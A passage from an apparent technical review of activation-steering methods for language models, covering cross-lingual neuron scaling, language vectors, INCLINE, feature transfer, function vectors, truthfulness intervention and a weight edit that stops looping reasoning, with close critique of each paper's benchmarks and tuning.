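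### Scaling neurons

Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar propose a scaling method, CLAS (no relation to CLaS-Bench), in *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*. It acts on the product of the gate and the up-projection. If h is the list of these products in one layer, the edit is

h becomes h * (1 − λM_shared + αM_specific)

M_specific is a list with a 1 for each neuron active in only one language and a 0 for all others. M_shared is the same kind of list for neurons active in several languages. The experimenters choose α, and λ is the number of language-specific neurons in the layer divided by the number of shared ones.

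Suppose a layer has 500 language-specific neurons and 10,000 shared ones, so λ is 0.05. CLAS multiplies the activation of each shared neuron by 0.95 and that of each language-specific neuron by 1 + α, which is 1.5 if α is 0.5 and 0 if α is −1. It does not edit activations for English inputs.

Pokharel and colleagues sorted the neurons by averaging each one's activation over 100 XQuAD samples in 12 languages. They chose layers near the end of the network (24 to 29 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 20 to 25 in Qwen 2.5 7B), where many neurons are active in some languages but not all. On XStoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, Llama scored 83.4% without editing. Applying CLAS to the late layers raised the score to 85.6%, but applying it to the middle layers lowered it to 75.4%, and applying it to the early layers lowered it to 72.6%.

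#### The five benchmarks

Pokharel and colleagues compared CLAS with INCLINE and with their own version of Mondal and colleagues' mean replacement. INCLINE uses learned matrices to move a language's representations towards English. Both models were instruction-tuned. PAWS-X asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, and the Harry Potter quiz tests factual knowledge. XQuAD scores are F1, and the other scores are accuracy.

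| Model | Test | No edit | Mean replacement | INCLINE | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | XNLI | 42.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 45.0 |
| | XStoryCloze | 83.4 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 |
| | PAWS-X | 65.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| | Harry Potter | 51.6 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 52.6 |
| | XQuAD | 26.9 | 27.0 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen | XNLI | 59.1 | 59.1 | 41.3 | 59.3 |
| | XStoryCloze | 78.7 | 79.0 | 61.1 | 79.7 |
| | PAWS-X | 78.6 | 79.0 | 68.3 | 79.1 |
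| | Harry Potter | 53.7 | 49.6 | 28.4 | 55.5 |
| | XQuAD | 32.7 | 21.8 | 18.4 | 33.9 |

CLAS raised all ten averages, by 0.2 to 5.3 points, and beat mean replacement every time, though by only 0.04 points on PAWS-X in Qwen. Mean replacement lowered seven of the ten averages, which supports Mondal and colleagues' negative result in a new setting. Its largest average loss was on XQuAD in Qwen, where the effect varied widely by language. German fell from 34.8 to 12.0, while Greek rose from 37.1 to 49.0.

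The comparison with INCLINE is less fair because Pokharel and colleagues fixed its strength at one value, although it is normally tuned for each language. INCLINE still beat CLAS on XQuAD in Llama.

Some of CLAS's gains are small enough to be noise. On the Harry Potter quiz, the gains were 1.0 and 1.8 points. The quiz has 300 questions in each of four languages other than English, so each average has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Pokharel and colleagues also tuned α for each task and don't mention using separate examples to do so. If they picked the best α on the test questions, the gains would be slightly inflated.

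#### The best setting is partly an overwrite

CLAS is meant to adjust activations in proportion to their original values, and Pokharel and colleagues criticise mean replacement for discarding useful variation. But on XStoryCloze and XQuAD, the best α for both models was −1, which multiplies every language-specific neuron's activation by zero. The two largest gains on these tests therefore came from deleting those neurons' activity and slightly weakening the shared neurons. On some other tests, a positive α worked better.

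The table doesn't isolate the benefit of scaling, because CLAS and mean replacement differ in the constant they write, how the experimenters select neurons, and whether they tune the strength to the task. A more direct test would keep CLAS's neurons and layers and compare setting activations to zero, replacing them with their mean, and multiplying them by a factor such as 0.5.

It's also doubtful that the gains come from adjusting the test language's neurons. Swahili, Basque and Indonesian gained the most on XStoryCloze in Llama, at 7.1, 4.9 and 4.6 points, but none of them is among XQuAD's 12 languages. If Pokharel and colleagues used the XQuAD categories for every test, as their description implies, CLAS could not identify Swahili neurons. The five test languages outside XQuAD gained 3.0 points on average, compared with 1.4 for the five in it.

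### Better understanding or better-formed answers?

The instruction-tuned Llama's F1 on XQuAD was only 23.5 in English before any edit. In *Language Arithmetics*, the base version of the same model scored 61.6 in English with a different prompt. The instruction-tuned model can surely find more answers than its score suggests, so something other than its ability to find them must have lowered the score.

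Two German examples from Pokharel and colleagues suggest the cause. Asked whose English Bible translation the Luther Bible influenced, the unedited model correctly named William Tyndale, then continued for another 13 words. With CLAS, it stopped after the name. If the reference answer is "William Tyndale", the long answer has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 2/15, for an F1 of 0.24, while the short answer has an F1 of 1. In the other example, the unedited model gave the right answer and then began to repeat it.

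With CLAS, F1 rose by 12.3 points in German and 16.3 in Spanish. Some of this gain may come from better reading comprehension, but much of it could come from shorter answers. To measure the effect of length, one could cut every answer after its first sentence and rescore the edited and unedited models. If the gap closed, limiting answer length would work as well as the edit.

Answer length can't explain the XNLI gains, because the model's answer was taken to be the most probable of the three label words, so every answer was valid. But the edits may have reduced a bias towards one label. Suppose a model nearly always gives "Neutral" the highest probability, but gives "Contradiction" a somewhat higher probability on contradictory pairs than on other pairs. Its accuracy is then close to 33%, and an edit that lowers the probability of "Neutral" on every pair would raise it, although the model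 distinguishes the pairs no better than before. CLAS added 2.6 points in Llama, which started at 42.4%, but only 0.2 in Qwen, which started at 59.1%. This is consistent with reduced label bias, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

XStoryCloze is the best evidence that CLAS does more than fix the format of answers. Llama scored 83.4% without editing, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it was clearly already doing the task. The gain of 2.2 points over about 15,000 questions is too large to be chance. However, accuracy fell by 2.7 points in Arabic and 1.1 in Burmese.

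#### A test using wrong-language answers

Xie and colleagues provide a way to check whether gains follow the output language. They studied language neuron intervention, their name for overwriting a language's neurons with typical values from that language, in models already told clearly which language to use. They ranked neurons by Kojima and colleagues' method, took 1,000 from each end of the ranking, and set each to its median value for the language. Four instruction-tuned models then answered questions and summarised news articles in six languages.

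The evaluation measured how often replies were in the wrong language and, using ROUGE-L, how closely they matched a reference text. ROUGE-L rewards words that appear in the same order as in the reference, so a good answer in the wrong language scores close to zero.

The paper reports that the edit reduced wrong-language replies by 0.83% on average, but the 48 results in its table average a reduction of about 2.5 points. Most of that reduction comes from two results for the model BLOOMZ in Japanese, where wrong-language replies fell from 72% to 25% on questions and from 85% to 46% on summaries. Without those two results, the average reduction is 0.8 points.

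Grouping the 48 results by the change in wrong-language replies shows how closely quality followed language:

| Change in wrong-language replies | Results | Change in ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by 4 points or more | 16 | Rose in 14, unchanged in 2 |
| Changed by 3 points or less | 23 | Never more than 0.01 either way |
| Rose by 4 points or more | 9 | Never rose |

Scores rose when the edit put more replies in the right language, fell when it put more in the wrong one, and hardly changed when the language hardly changed. For Llama 3 in Spanish, French, Hindi and Indonesian, at most 1% of replies were in the wrong language before the edit, and no score improved.

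The edit still changed what the replies said. Xie and colleagues compared the meaning of each reply with the reference before and after the edit. On Japanese questions, 19% of Llama 3's replies moved closer to the reference and 18% moved further away. In Llama 2 7B, which had more wrong-language replies to correct, 31% moved closer and 7% moved further away.

Many replies stayed in the wrong language because the edit usually didn't raise the probability of words in the target language enough to overtake the model's first choice. The model always wrote the most probable token, so these smaller increases had no effect on the text.

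*Neural FOXP2* (2026), another additive method, strengthens Hindi or Spanish neurons in the early and middle layers of Llama 3 8B and shifts English neurons the other way. The paper reports gains on translation, question answering, inference and summarisation. Output language could also explain part of this improvement. The paper aims to make Hindi or Spanish the model's default language, which would raise translation and summary scores whenever the unedited model had drifted into English.

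#### Is there a real disagreement?

Overwriting can also produce small gains in models without fine-tuning. Rahmanisa and colleagues overwrote LAPE neurons with high values in six models and tested the models on story reasoning, pronoun resolution and exam-style knowledge. When they overwrote the neurons for the language being tested, average accuracy rose in 12 of 18 cases, and the changes ranged from −0.8 to +1.3 points. The improvement over Mondal and colleagues' results may therefore be due as much to using prompted instead of fine-tuned models as to adding instead of overwriting.

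Overwriting other languages' neurons lowered the average in 17 of 18 cases, by as much as 7.2 points. Gurgurov and colleagues found mostly neutral or positive effects when they added to other languages' neurons. This is some evidence that addition is safer, although the models, tasks and values all differed.

The two replies therefore don't contradict Mondal and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models probably had few faults left for an edit to correct by accident. To settle whether addition or scaling helps cross-lingual transfer, someone would need to try both on the fine-tuned models where overwriting failed, using the same edits on random neurons as a control.

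### Expert neurons

Language neurons are a special case of expert neurons, whose activations predict whether a text contains some concept, such as a word, a style or a language. Sundar, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *Steering into New Embedding Spaces*, trace the method to Suau and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that setting expert neurons to their mean activation on text containing a concept makes a model more likely to write about it. In 2024, Suau and colleagues reduced toxic text by damping the neurons that detect it.

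Damping multiplies an activation by a factor k between 0 and 1, which weakens the neuron but keeps some of its variation. The average squared change is (1 − k)² times that of zeroing, so halving an activation causes only a quarter of the squared change. This makes damping gentler when a neuron that detects toxic text also does something useful. However, Sundar and colleagues note that interventions of this kind raise perplexity.

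In their own experiments, overwriting helped a great deal on one task. They scored how well each neuron separated one language from the others using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random sentence in that language activates the neuron more than a random sentence in another language does. They then set the activations of the highest-scoring neurons to their means in that language, using 100 neurons in BLOOM 7B and 2,000 each in Aya 8B and PolyLM 13B.

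The task was to find the translation of a sentence among about 1,000 candidates in another language. Each sentence was represented by the average of the model's last-layer vectors, and the candidate whose average was closest in direction to the original sentence's was taken as the translation. Editing the Spanish neurons improved retrieval from Spanish for most languages in Aya, with a median gain of 32%, and the best results overall were about twice the original accuracy. The median gain was 14% in BLOOM and only 0.5% in PolyLM.

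When Sundar and colleagues wrote the same values into randomly chosen neurons instead, retrieval got worse in Aya and PolyLM and mostly stayed the same in BLOOM. The Spanish edit also helped with language pairs that didn't include Spanish, such as finding Hebrew translations of Persian sentences.

Overwriting may help here because it removes information that the task doesn't need. It sets the chosen neurons to the same values whether the sentence is in Persian or Hebrew, so they no longer contribute to the difference between a sentence and its translation. In Aya, the average cosine distance between languages fell from 0.72 to 0.19. But smaller distances can't fully explain the gains, because languages whose distance shrank more didn't reliably improve more.

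The edit preserved differences in meaning within a language. On a paraphrase-matching test, top-1 accuracy after the Spanish edit stayed at 80% in BLOOM and rose from 85% to 86% in Aya and from 52% to 56% in PolyLM. But perplexity rose with the number of neurons edited, so an edit that makes a model's vectors better for matching translations can still make the model worse at generating text.

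## Can a vector added to the residual stream improve performance in another language?

Adding a vector to the residual stream has improved performance in another language in several experiments, usually by one to five points. One such edit also worked on a model fine-tuned in English, the setting where overwriting neurons had failed. But most of the gains relied on labelled examples in the target language, at least to choose the strength of the edit.

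### Building a language vector

The simplest version comes from *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Kirtane and Huang, 2026). In-context learning means that the model picks up a task from worked examples in the prompt, without training. The paper's prompts had six examples in English, followed by a question in another language.

To build a vector for Swahili, they ran the same questions and answers through the model in English and in Swahili. They averaged the residual stream at one layer over all the tokens of each text, and then averaged the differences over N pairs of texts:

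v = (1/N) Σ (h_Swahili − h_English)

During the test they added αv at that layer. Setting α to 1 moves the average English state onto the average Swahili state, and setting it to 3 overshoots by 2v. For Llama 3.1 8B, they selected an α of 3, the largest they tried, for all 14 XNLI languages. So the edit probably does something other than make English examples look like Swahili ones, at least on XNLI.

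The table shows average accuracy before and after the edit for three instruction-tuned models on XNLI, the MGSM mathematics problems and MSVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems.

| Model | MGSM | XNLI | MSVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0 → 65.9 | 61.4 → 64.3 | 65.8 → 68.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.0 → 71.8 | 74.8 → 75.5 | 75.2 → 76.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.6 → 84.2 | 72.7 → 74.7 | 82.1 → 83.9 |

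Better control of the output language can't explain these gains, because the prompts required either English reasoning and a number, or an English label.

Giving Llama the six examples in the language of the question raised its MGSM score to 68.2%, so the vector produced about two-thirds of that improvement. Having Llama translate the examples gave 66.1%, almost the same score as with the vector. Kirtane and Huang point out that this translation used 324 extra tokens per question. However, a fixed set of six examples would need to be translated only once per language.

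### How much of the gain comes from the language?

Adding the wrong vector also helped a little. These are Llama's average MGSM scores with different vectors, all scaled to the length of the correct one:

| Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0 |
| Random direction | 62.4 |
| Most distant language | 62.1 |
| Nearest language | 63.6 |
| The question's own language | 65.9 |

The correct vector beat random ones by 3.4 points, which is good evidence that the direction matters. The evidence is weaker on XNLI, where random vectors reached 63.4% and so produced about two-thirds of the language vector's gain.

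The way the settings were chosen may partly explain why even random vectors help. For each language, the experimenters searched over six layers, four strengths and four sets of tokens to edit (the examples, the boundary after them, the question or the whole prompt). They say they chose among these using separate validation questions. Yet in all 12 MGSM languages, the reported score equals the highest of the test scores for the four sets of tokens. In German, for example, the four scores were 75.0, 66.7, 69.1 and 64.3, and the reported score was 75.0. Validation on 83 questions would be unlikely to pick the highest-scoring set in every language. If the test scores influenced the choice, they inflated the gains for both real and random vectors.

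Using one setting for all languages avoids most of this problem. It produced gains of 2.0 points on MGSM, 1.5 on XNLI and 1.6 on MSVAMP, which are safer estimates of the method's effect.

#### Carrying a vector over to another language or task

Related languages have similar vectors. The vectors for Hindi and Urdu are almost parallel, although the languages use different scripts. Adding the Catalan vector raised Galician accuracy on MGSM from 64.3% to 71.4%, close to the 73.8% reached with the Galician vector.

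Transfer between tasks was less consistent. The next table shows Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on each task with a vector from another task, averaged over the languages the two tasks share.

| Source of the vector | Tested on | No edit | Borrowed vector | Task's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | MGSM | 73.6 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| MGSM | XNLI | 75.2 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| MSVAMP | MGSM | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.3 |
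| MGSM | MSVAMP | 75.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| MSVAMP | XNLI | 75.2 | 74.0 | 75.9 |
| XNLI | MSVAMP | 76.1 | 75.8 | 77.6 |

MGSM and MSVAMP both consist of arithmetic word problems, but vectors transferred less well between them than between MGSM and XNLI. This has no obvious explanation if the vectors mainly represent language. Some of the difference may be noise, since the MGSM test had only 84 questions per language.

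Vectors that need no task examples are the most relevant to zero-shot transfer. When Kirtane and Huang built vectors for Llama from general translated sentences, accuracy rose by 1.0 point on MGSM and 0.7 on MSVAMP but fell by 2.5 on XNLI. A vector from a different mathematics dataset did better, raising MGSM accuracy from 63.5% to 65.9% in nine languages, with all settings chosen on that dataset. The method therefore doesn't need questions from the test benchmark, but this vector still needed mathematics problems in the target language.

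### INCLINE: a shift that depends on the input

A language vector shifts every state by the same amount. INCLINE instead learns a matrix, so the shift varies with the input, and it aims to move other languages towards English. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, took 500 sentences in a language such as Portuguese, with their English translations. For each layer, they recorded the state at each sentence's last token, h for Portuguese and e for English, and looked for the matrix W that minimises

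Σ ‖Wh − e‖²

At test time they edited only the last token of the prompt, at every layer:

h becomes h + αWh

Five hundred pairs are too few to determine W. In Llama 3 8B, one of the models tested, a state has 4,096 entries, so W has 16.8 million, but the pairs give only about 2 million equations. Many matrices therefore fit the training sentences perfectly. Standard software would return the smallest of them, which ignores any part of a new state that lies outside the directions covered by the 500 sentences.

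#### Strength and sign

Wang and colleagues used validation results to tune α between −1 and 1 for each language. Suppose that W works perfectly, so that Wh = e. With α = 1, the result is h + e, which points in the same direction as the midpoint between h and e. The extra length matters little because layers rescale their input. With α = −0.5, the result is h − 0.5e, which points in the same direction as h + (h − e), a point on the far side of h from English.

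On XStoryCloze, the story-ending test, the best α was positive for Spanish and negative for Chinese. The researchers suggest that the sign depends on how closely a language is related to English. Since the best α for Chinese is negative, the edit can't be helping there by moving activations towards English.

The opposite signs also mean that no single strength suits both languages. This probably explains much of INCLINE's poor performance as a baseline for CLAS. Pokharel and colleagues used one fixed strength, and INCLINE lowered nine of ten averages.

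#### Original results

With tuned strengths, INCLINE improved the average on all nine benchmarks in the original paper. Two were translation tests, where it gained 2.1 and 0.5 points in BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The table shows the other seven. The model was BLOOMZ 7B on every benchmark except MGSM, where it was a version of Llama 2 trained for mathematics.

| Test | No edit | Fixed vector | INCLINE | Google Translate into English |
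|---|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 75.0 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 76.6 |
| XCOPA (causes and effects) | 61.6 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 73.3 |
| XWinograd (pronouns) | 57.1 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| XCSQA (common sense) | 47.4 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 58.5 |
| XNLI (inference) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 48.1 | 50.7 |
| MZsRE (facts) | 40.0 | 42.9 | 43.2 | 73.6 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 39.4 | 39.4 | 42.9 | 46.7 |

The matrix beat a fixed steering vector every time, mostly by one or two points. But translating the question into English worked better than either edit on five of the seven tests, sometimes by a wide margin.

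#### INCLINE after fine-tuning on English

In a further experiment, the most important for zero-shot transfer, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned BLOOMZ on English task data. INCLINE then raised the model's average accuracy on XNLI from 69.7% to 71.2%. All 12 languages improved, by between 0.4 and 2.9 points. Hindi rose from 72.4% to 73.9% and Vietnamese from 77.6% to 78.6%. With about 5,000 test pairs per language, such a consistent gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

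Mondal and colleagues also edited models fine-tuned on English XNLI, but their best gain in any language was 0.6 points. So a test-time edit can improve a fine-tuned model, though this edit needed translated sentences and labelled validation examples in each language. The models also differ. BLOOMZ started lower than Llama 3.1 in Hindi and Vietnamese, and its largest gain was in German, which Wang and colleagues classify as unseen in its training.

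### Changing the language of a reply is a different goal

In *CLaS-Bench*, steering with a vector scored 84.5, while asking for the language in the prompt scored about 67. The benchmark grades whether a reply is relevant and in the requested language, but it has no reference answers, so a fluent reply with the wrong facts can get full marks.

The vector led partly because the prompts often failed to change the language. When the target was English, prompting scored only 7.1. In one example, the model answered a Russian question in Russian despite the added request "Respond in English". These requests were short sentences attached to the question, and a firmer instruction might have worked better.

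A direction that identifies a language well may still be poor for steering. Linear classifiers in *CLaS-Bench* recognised the language of a hidden state with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, but steering with the directions they learned scored just 48.6. The best steering strength also depended on the layer. In early layers, a small vector was enough and a large one made the text incoherent. Later layers needed larger vectors, and the text stayed coherent with them.

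### Removing language to help reasoning

If language and reasoning are partly separate inside a model, weakening the language signal might help it reason. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Less Language is More* on ten models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They translated 7,500 English mathematics problems into ten languages and, for each language, averaged the residual stream at each problem's last token. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of variation, to identify the few directions that best separate these averages.

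If the columns of S are those directions, each of length 1, the edit is

h becomes h − λSSᵀh

Here SSᵀh is the part of h that lies along a few language directions. The edit multiplies this part by 1 − λ at the prompt tokens and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Zhao and colleagues call this ablation, but in the main experiments λ was at most 0.4 in the middle layers, so at least 60% of the language part remained. In the higher layers they used negative values of λ, which strengthened it by up to 40%, to keep the reply in the right language.

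Adding the vector raised average accuracy in all ten models on MGSM, XWinograd and a multilingual exam test. The MGSM gains ranged from 0.5 to 3.5 points. Even Qwen 3 8B, which had the highest MGSM score before the edit, improved from 84.2% to 85.4%.

#### Reasons to discount the gains

The paper describes a grid search over λ "to find the best results" but doesn't mention separate validation questions. If the search used the test questions, picking the best of many settings would raise the scores even if the edit did nothing useful.

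The English results make it more likely that some of the improvement comes from tuning. According to Zhao and colleagues, the edit leaves English states largely unchanged and moves the states of other languages towards them. Yet English accuracy on XWinograd rose in nine of the ten models, by 2.3 points on average across all ten. The paper also gives two MGSM averages for the same unedited 3-billion-parameter model, 56.4% and 55.8%, so a gain of half a point is within ordinary variation. A search over the same number of random directions would show how much tuning contributes.

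The paper also compares the edit with extra training. The edit raised the 3-billion-parameter model's MGSM accuracy to 59.0%, close to the 60.3% from reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning reached 49.1%, but all 11 of its scores are exact multiples of 10. That would be very unlikely with 250 questions per language, so these scores may come from a much smaller test.

#### Did the models just switch to English?

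Removing more of the language signal raised accuracy but also pushed replies into English. Models tend to reason better in English, so the switch alone could have caused the improvement. However, the main experiments restored the signal in the higher layers, and in those experiments the share of replies in the question's language hardly fell in any model. In Qwen 2.5 7B on MGSM, that share rose from 80% to 84%, while accuracy rose by 0.9 points. Removing the signal in the top layers without restoring it sharply reduced that share.

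These results seem to conflict with those for the language vectors. Zhao and colleagues found that strengthening the language signal lowered accuracy. Kirtane and Huang, however, raised Llama's MGSM average from 61.0% to 63.9% by adding the vector to the question's tokens, which should make the question look even less like English. Their gain was only 1.5 points larger than the gain from random vectors, so the two findings may not actually conflict.

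### Transferring features from a high-resource language

The edits so far target language. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer reasoning instead in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a residual-stream state as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. Zhang and colleagues describe these features as a way to separate concepts that share the same neurons.

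For Korean, the researchers took problems that a model solved in English but not in Korean and recorded the most active feature at each token of its answers. They kept features that appeared in the correct English answers and never in the incorrect Korean ones. They then dropped the more frequent half of these, since such features often reflect generic writing patterns, along with the rarest tenth. The edit at layer 20 is

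h becomes h + α(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Each d is a feature's direction, and each w is that feature's average activation in correct English answers minus its average in correct Korean ones. The sum is the same for every token the model generates, so it is a steering vector built from selected features.

Adding a vector to the residual stream raised accuracy in every combination of two models, three benchmarks and up to four languages. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on MGSM in Thai rose from 78.4% to 82.4%. In some cases, accuracy was very low to begin with. On psychology questions with ten options in Swahili, the same model rose from 8.3% to 10.3%, which is only the level of guessing.

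The controls on MATH500, a harder mathematics test, gave mixed results:

| Edit to Gemma 2 9B | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| Selected features | 49.2 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Random features | 47.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 |
| Ordinary steering vector | 47.0 | 47.9 | 51.5 |

In Vietnamese, random features helped slightly more than the selected ones, so the gain doesn't depend on finding the right features. The Korean result is more encouraging, but 3.2 points is only ten of the 311 problems in the test.

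Suppressing the features in English provides better evidence. It lowered the English score of 56.9% by 2.9 to 6.8 points, depending on which language's feature set the researchers suppressed, while suppressing random features lowered it by 1.4 to 1.8 points. The features therefore seem to matter for solving these problems. The share of text in the target language changed by less than 1.5 points in 37 of 40 settings, so the model did not simply switch to English.

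However, Song and colleagues used the benchmark's own answers to select features, starting from the questions where performance in the target language could improve. The gains could well be smaller on new questions. Features selected for Korean raised MGSM accuracy in Bengali from 75.6% to 78.8%, but this isn't an independent test either, because MGSM has the same problems in every language.

### What the successes have in common

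All four methods used parallel data, and the more closely the data matched the test, the better the edit worked. Language vectors built from task questions worked better than those built from general sentences. When Wang and colleagues replaced news and web sentences with 500 professional translations, INCLINE's average score on one translation test rose from 48.2 to 50.9. They attribute the gain to the quality of the translations, but the new sentences also came from the same collection as the test.

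The best layer differs between methods. Language vectors mostly worked best at layers 5 and 10, and removal worked best in the middle of the network. INCLINE edited every layer. When Wang and colleagues tried editing single layers, later ones helped more and some middle ones caused substantial losses. These methods edit different tokens for different purposes, so the best layer for one is a poor guide to the best layer for another.

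INCLINE's largest gains were due to weak baselines. On XStoryCloze, where guessing gets 50%, it raised Mistral 7B's average by 8.6 points. Most of that came from Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, where the unedited model scored 18%, 25% and 3%. Scores that far below chance mean the model often failed to give a valid answer, and all three were still below 50% after the edit. The average gain in the other four languages was 2.0 points. But INCLINE also improved the fine-tuned model, so a low starting score isn't essential.

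Tuning is harder to avoid. A researcher with no labelled Hindi examples could choose the steering strength using languages that have them, but INCLINE's strengths for Spanish and Chinese have opposite signs, so the chosen strength might not work for Hindi. Language vectors are more promising here because one shared setting gave a small average gain on all three tasks. A proper test would choose the setting on one group of languages and measure the gains on another.

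## When has steering improved a task outside translation between languages?

Steering has raised scores by 30 to 75 percentage points on some tasks that don't involve a change of language, far more than most cross-lingual edits did. The unedited models scored very low, usually for reasons other than a lack of ability. One model had no way to tell which task to do, and another repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

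### Function vectors

A prompt containing only the word "hot" doesn't indicate that the user wants its opposite. A few worked examples, such as "big: small", make the task clear. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, condensed such examples into a single vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations often made the model do the task when the prompt had no examples.

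The vector comes from attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer that each add a vector to the residual stream. To build a vector for antonyms, Todd and colleagues ran the model on prompts with worked examples, kept the prompts it answered correctly, and averaged each head's output at the last token.

To find the heads that matter, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the pairs no longer followed a rule. They then overwrote one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, an early open model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten heads (out of 448) with the largest effect across all tasks. If ā₁ to ā₁₀ are those heads' averages for antonyms, the function vector is

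v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

They added v to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network.

The search for heads uses mean replacement, which mostly did harm in Mondal and colleagues' experiments. It helps here because it replaces output produced from misleading examples with a mean taken from good ones.

The table shows average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French words, past tenses and plurals.

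| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These tests included only questions that GPT-J answered correctly when given ten examples, so a score of 57.5% means that the vector elicited just over half of the answers the model could already give. The vector for capital cities is the same for France and Japan, so the knowledge that their capitals are Paris and Tokyo must come from the model's weights.

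A function vector can override the prompt. Given "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J incorrectly answered with an antonym 2.4% of the time without the antonym vector and 52.7% of the time with it.

The vector worked much better on some of the six tasks than on others, with 83.2% accuracy for capital cities but 19.7% for past tenses. Tasks involving lists were often harder. GPT-J scored 89% with ten examples and 18% with the vector when asked for the past tense of the last verb in a list. For the antonym of the last word, it scored 25% and 2%.

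Function vectors seem to do more than make the right kind of word more likely, although the vector for plurals does favour plural nouns. Todd and colleagues tested this by constructing vectors that favoured the same 100 top words as the originals. Replacing the originals with these vectors reduced accuracy on antonyms from 48.2% to 4.8%, but on capital cities only from 83.2% to 58.1%. Function vectors also had much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to process them.

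Triggering a task with such a vector is weak evidence that its direction represents that task at other strengths or in combination with other vectors. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) later trained a single vector that made a model do a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each triggered one task but triggered an unrelated one when added together. These vectors were trained to have these effects, so vectors averaged from ordinary activations may behave more simply.

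### Truthfulness

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, also edited a small number of attention heads, but chose them by how well their outputs distinguished true answers from false ones. Unlike LAPE, this method uses information about the task. They used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers, for a total of 5,918 question-answer pairs.

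Li and colleagues trained a probe for each attention head in LLaMA 7B. Each probe is a linear classifier that predicts from the head's output whether an answer is true. The best probe was right on 83.3% of held-out question-answer pairs. Always guessing "false" would score about 56%, because there are 4.1 false answers for every 3.2 true ones, though Li and colleagues give the chance level as 50%.

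They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token the model generated, added

ασθ

to each one's output. Here θ is a direction that separates true answers from false ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ, and α is the strength. If σ is 0.2 and α is 10, the edit moves the output by 2. Because a fixed matrix carries the head's output into the residual stream, this amounts to adding one constant steering vector in each edited layer.

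In Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, the edit raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. The gains on three other benchmarks were smaller. The main TruthfulQA score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by replying "I have no comment" to every question. If 90% of answers were truthful and 50% were informative, the score would be 45%. Li and colleagues found a tradeoff between truthfulness and helpfulness, and left users to choose α according to which mattered more to them.

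"Inference-Time Intervention: Eliciting Truthful Answers from a Language Model" interprets its results as evidence that the model contains correct information that it doesn't express. In LLaMA 7B, the probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. That gap probably overstates the hidden knowledge, because judging a given answer is easier than producing a correct one. The probes also learned from labelled TruthfulQA answers and may have relied partly on their style. If true answers tend to be more cautious, some of the improvement from steering could come from added caution, which would help less on ordinary factual questions.

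### Stopping repetitive reasoning

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra greatly improved the mathematics scores of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, without training it. In thinking mode, where Qwen3.5-0.8B can reason at length before answering, it often repeats the same few lines. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers in this mode reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

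The researchers presented the edit as a frontier model, Astra, reading and writing weights directly. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) objects that the experiment was closer to ordinary engineering, because Astra wrote Python programs and could run the small model on 50 batches of text.

#### How the edit works

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes how to compute a loop direction, r, from four pairs of short texts that Astra wrote. Each pair contains some productive reasoning and a version of it that loops. The direction is the small model's average residual stream on the looping texts minus its average on the productive ones, scaled to length 1.

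Astra then looked for feed-forward neurons that write along r. Let pⱼ be neuron j's activation (the gate times the up-projection) and dⱼ the vector it writes. The dot product r·dⱼ measures how far dⱼ points along r. In each of layers 15 and 19, Astra took the 64 neurons that wrote most along r on looping text and changed their vectors:

dⱼ becomes dⱼ − 6(r·dⱼ)r

Before the edit, these neurons together write an amount s along r at each token:

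s = p₁(r·d₁) + p₂(r·d₂) + … + p₆₄(r·d₆₄)

After the edit, they write −5s in this direction instead of s, so 0.1 becomes −0.5. What they write in other directions doesn't change.

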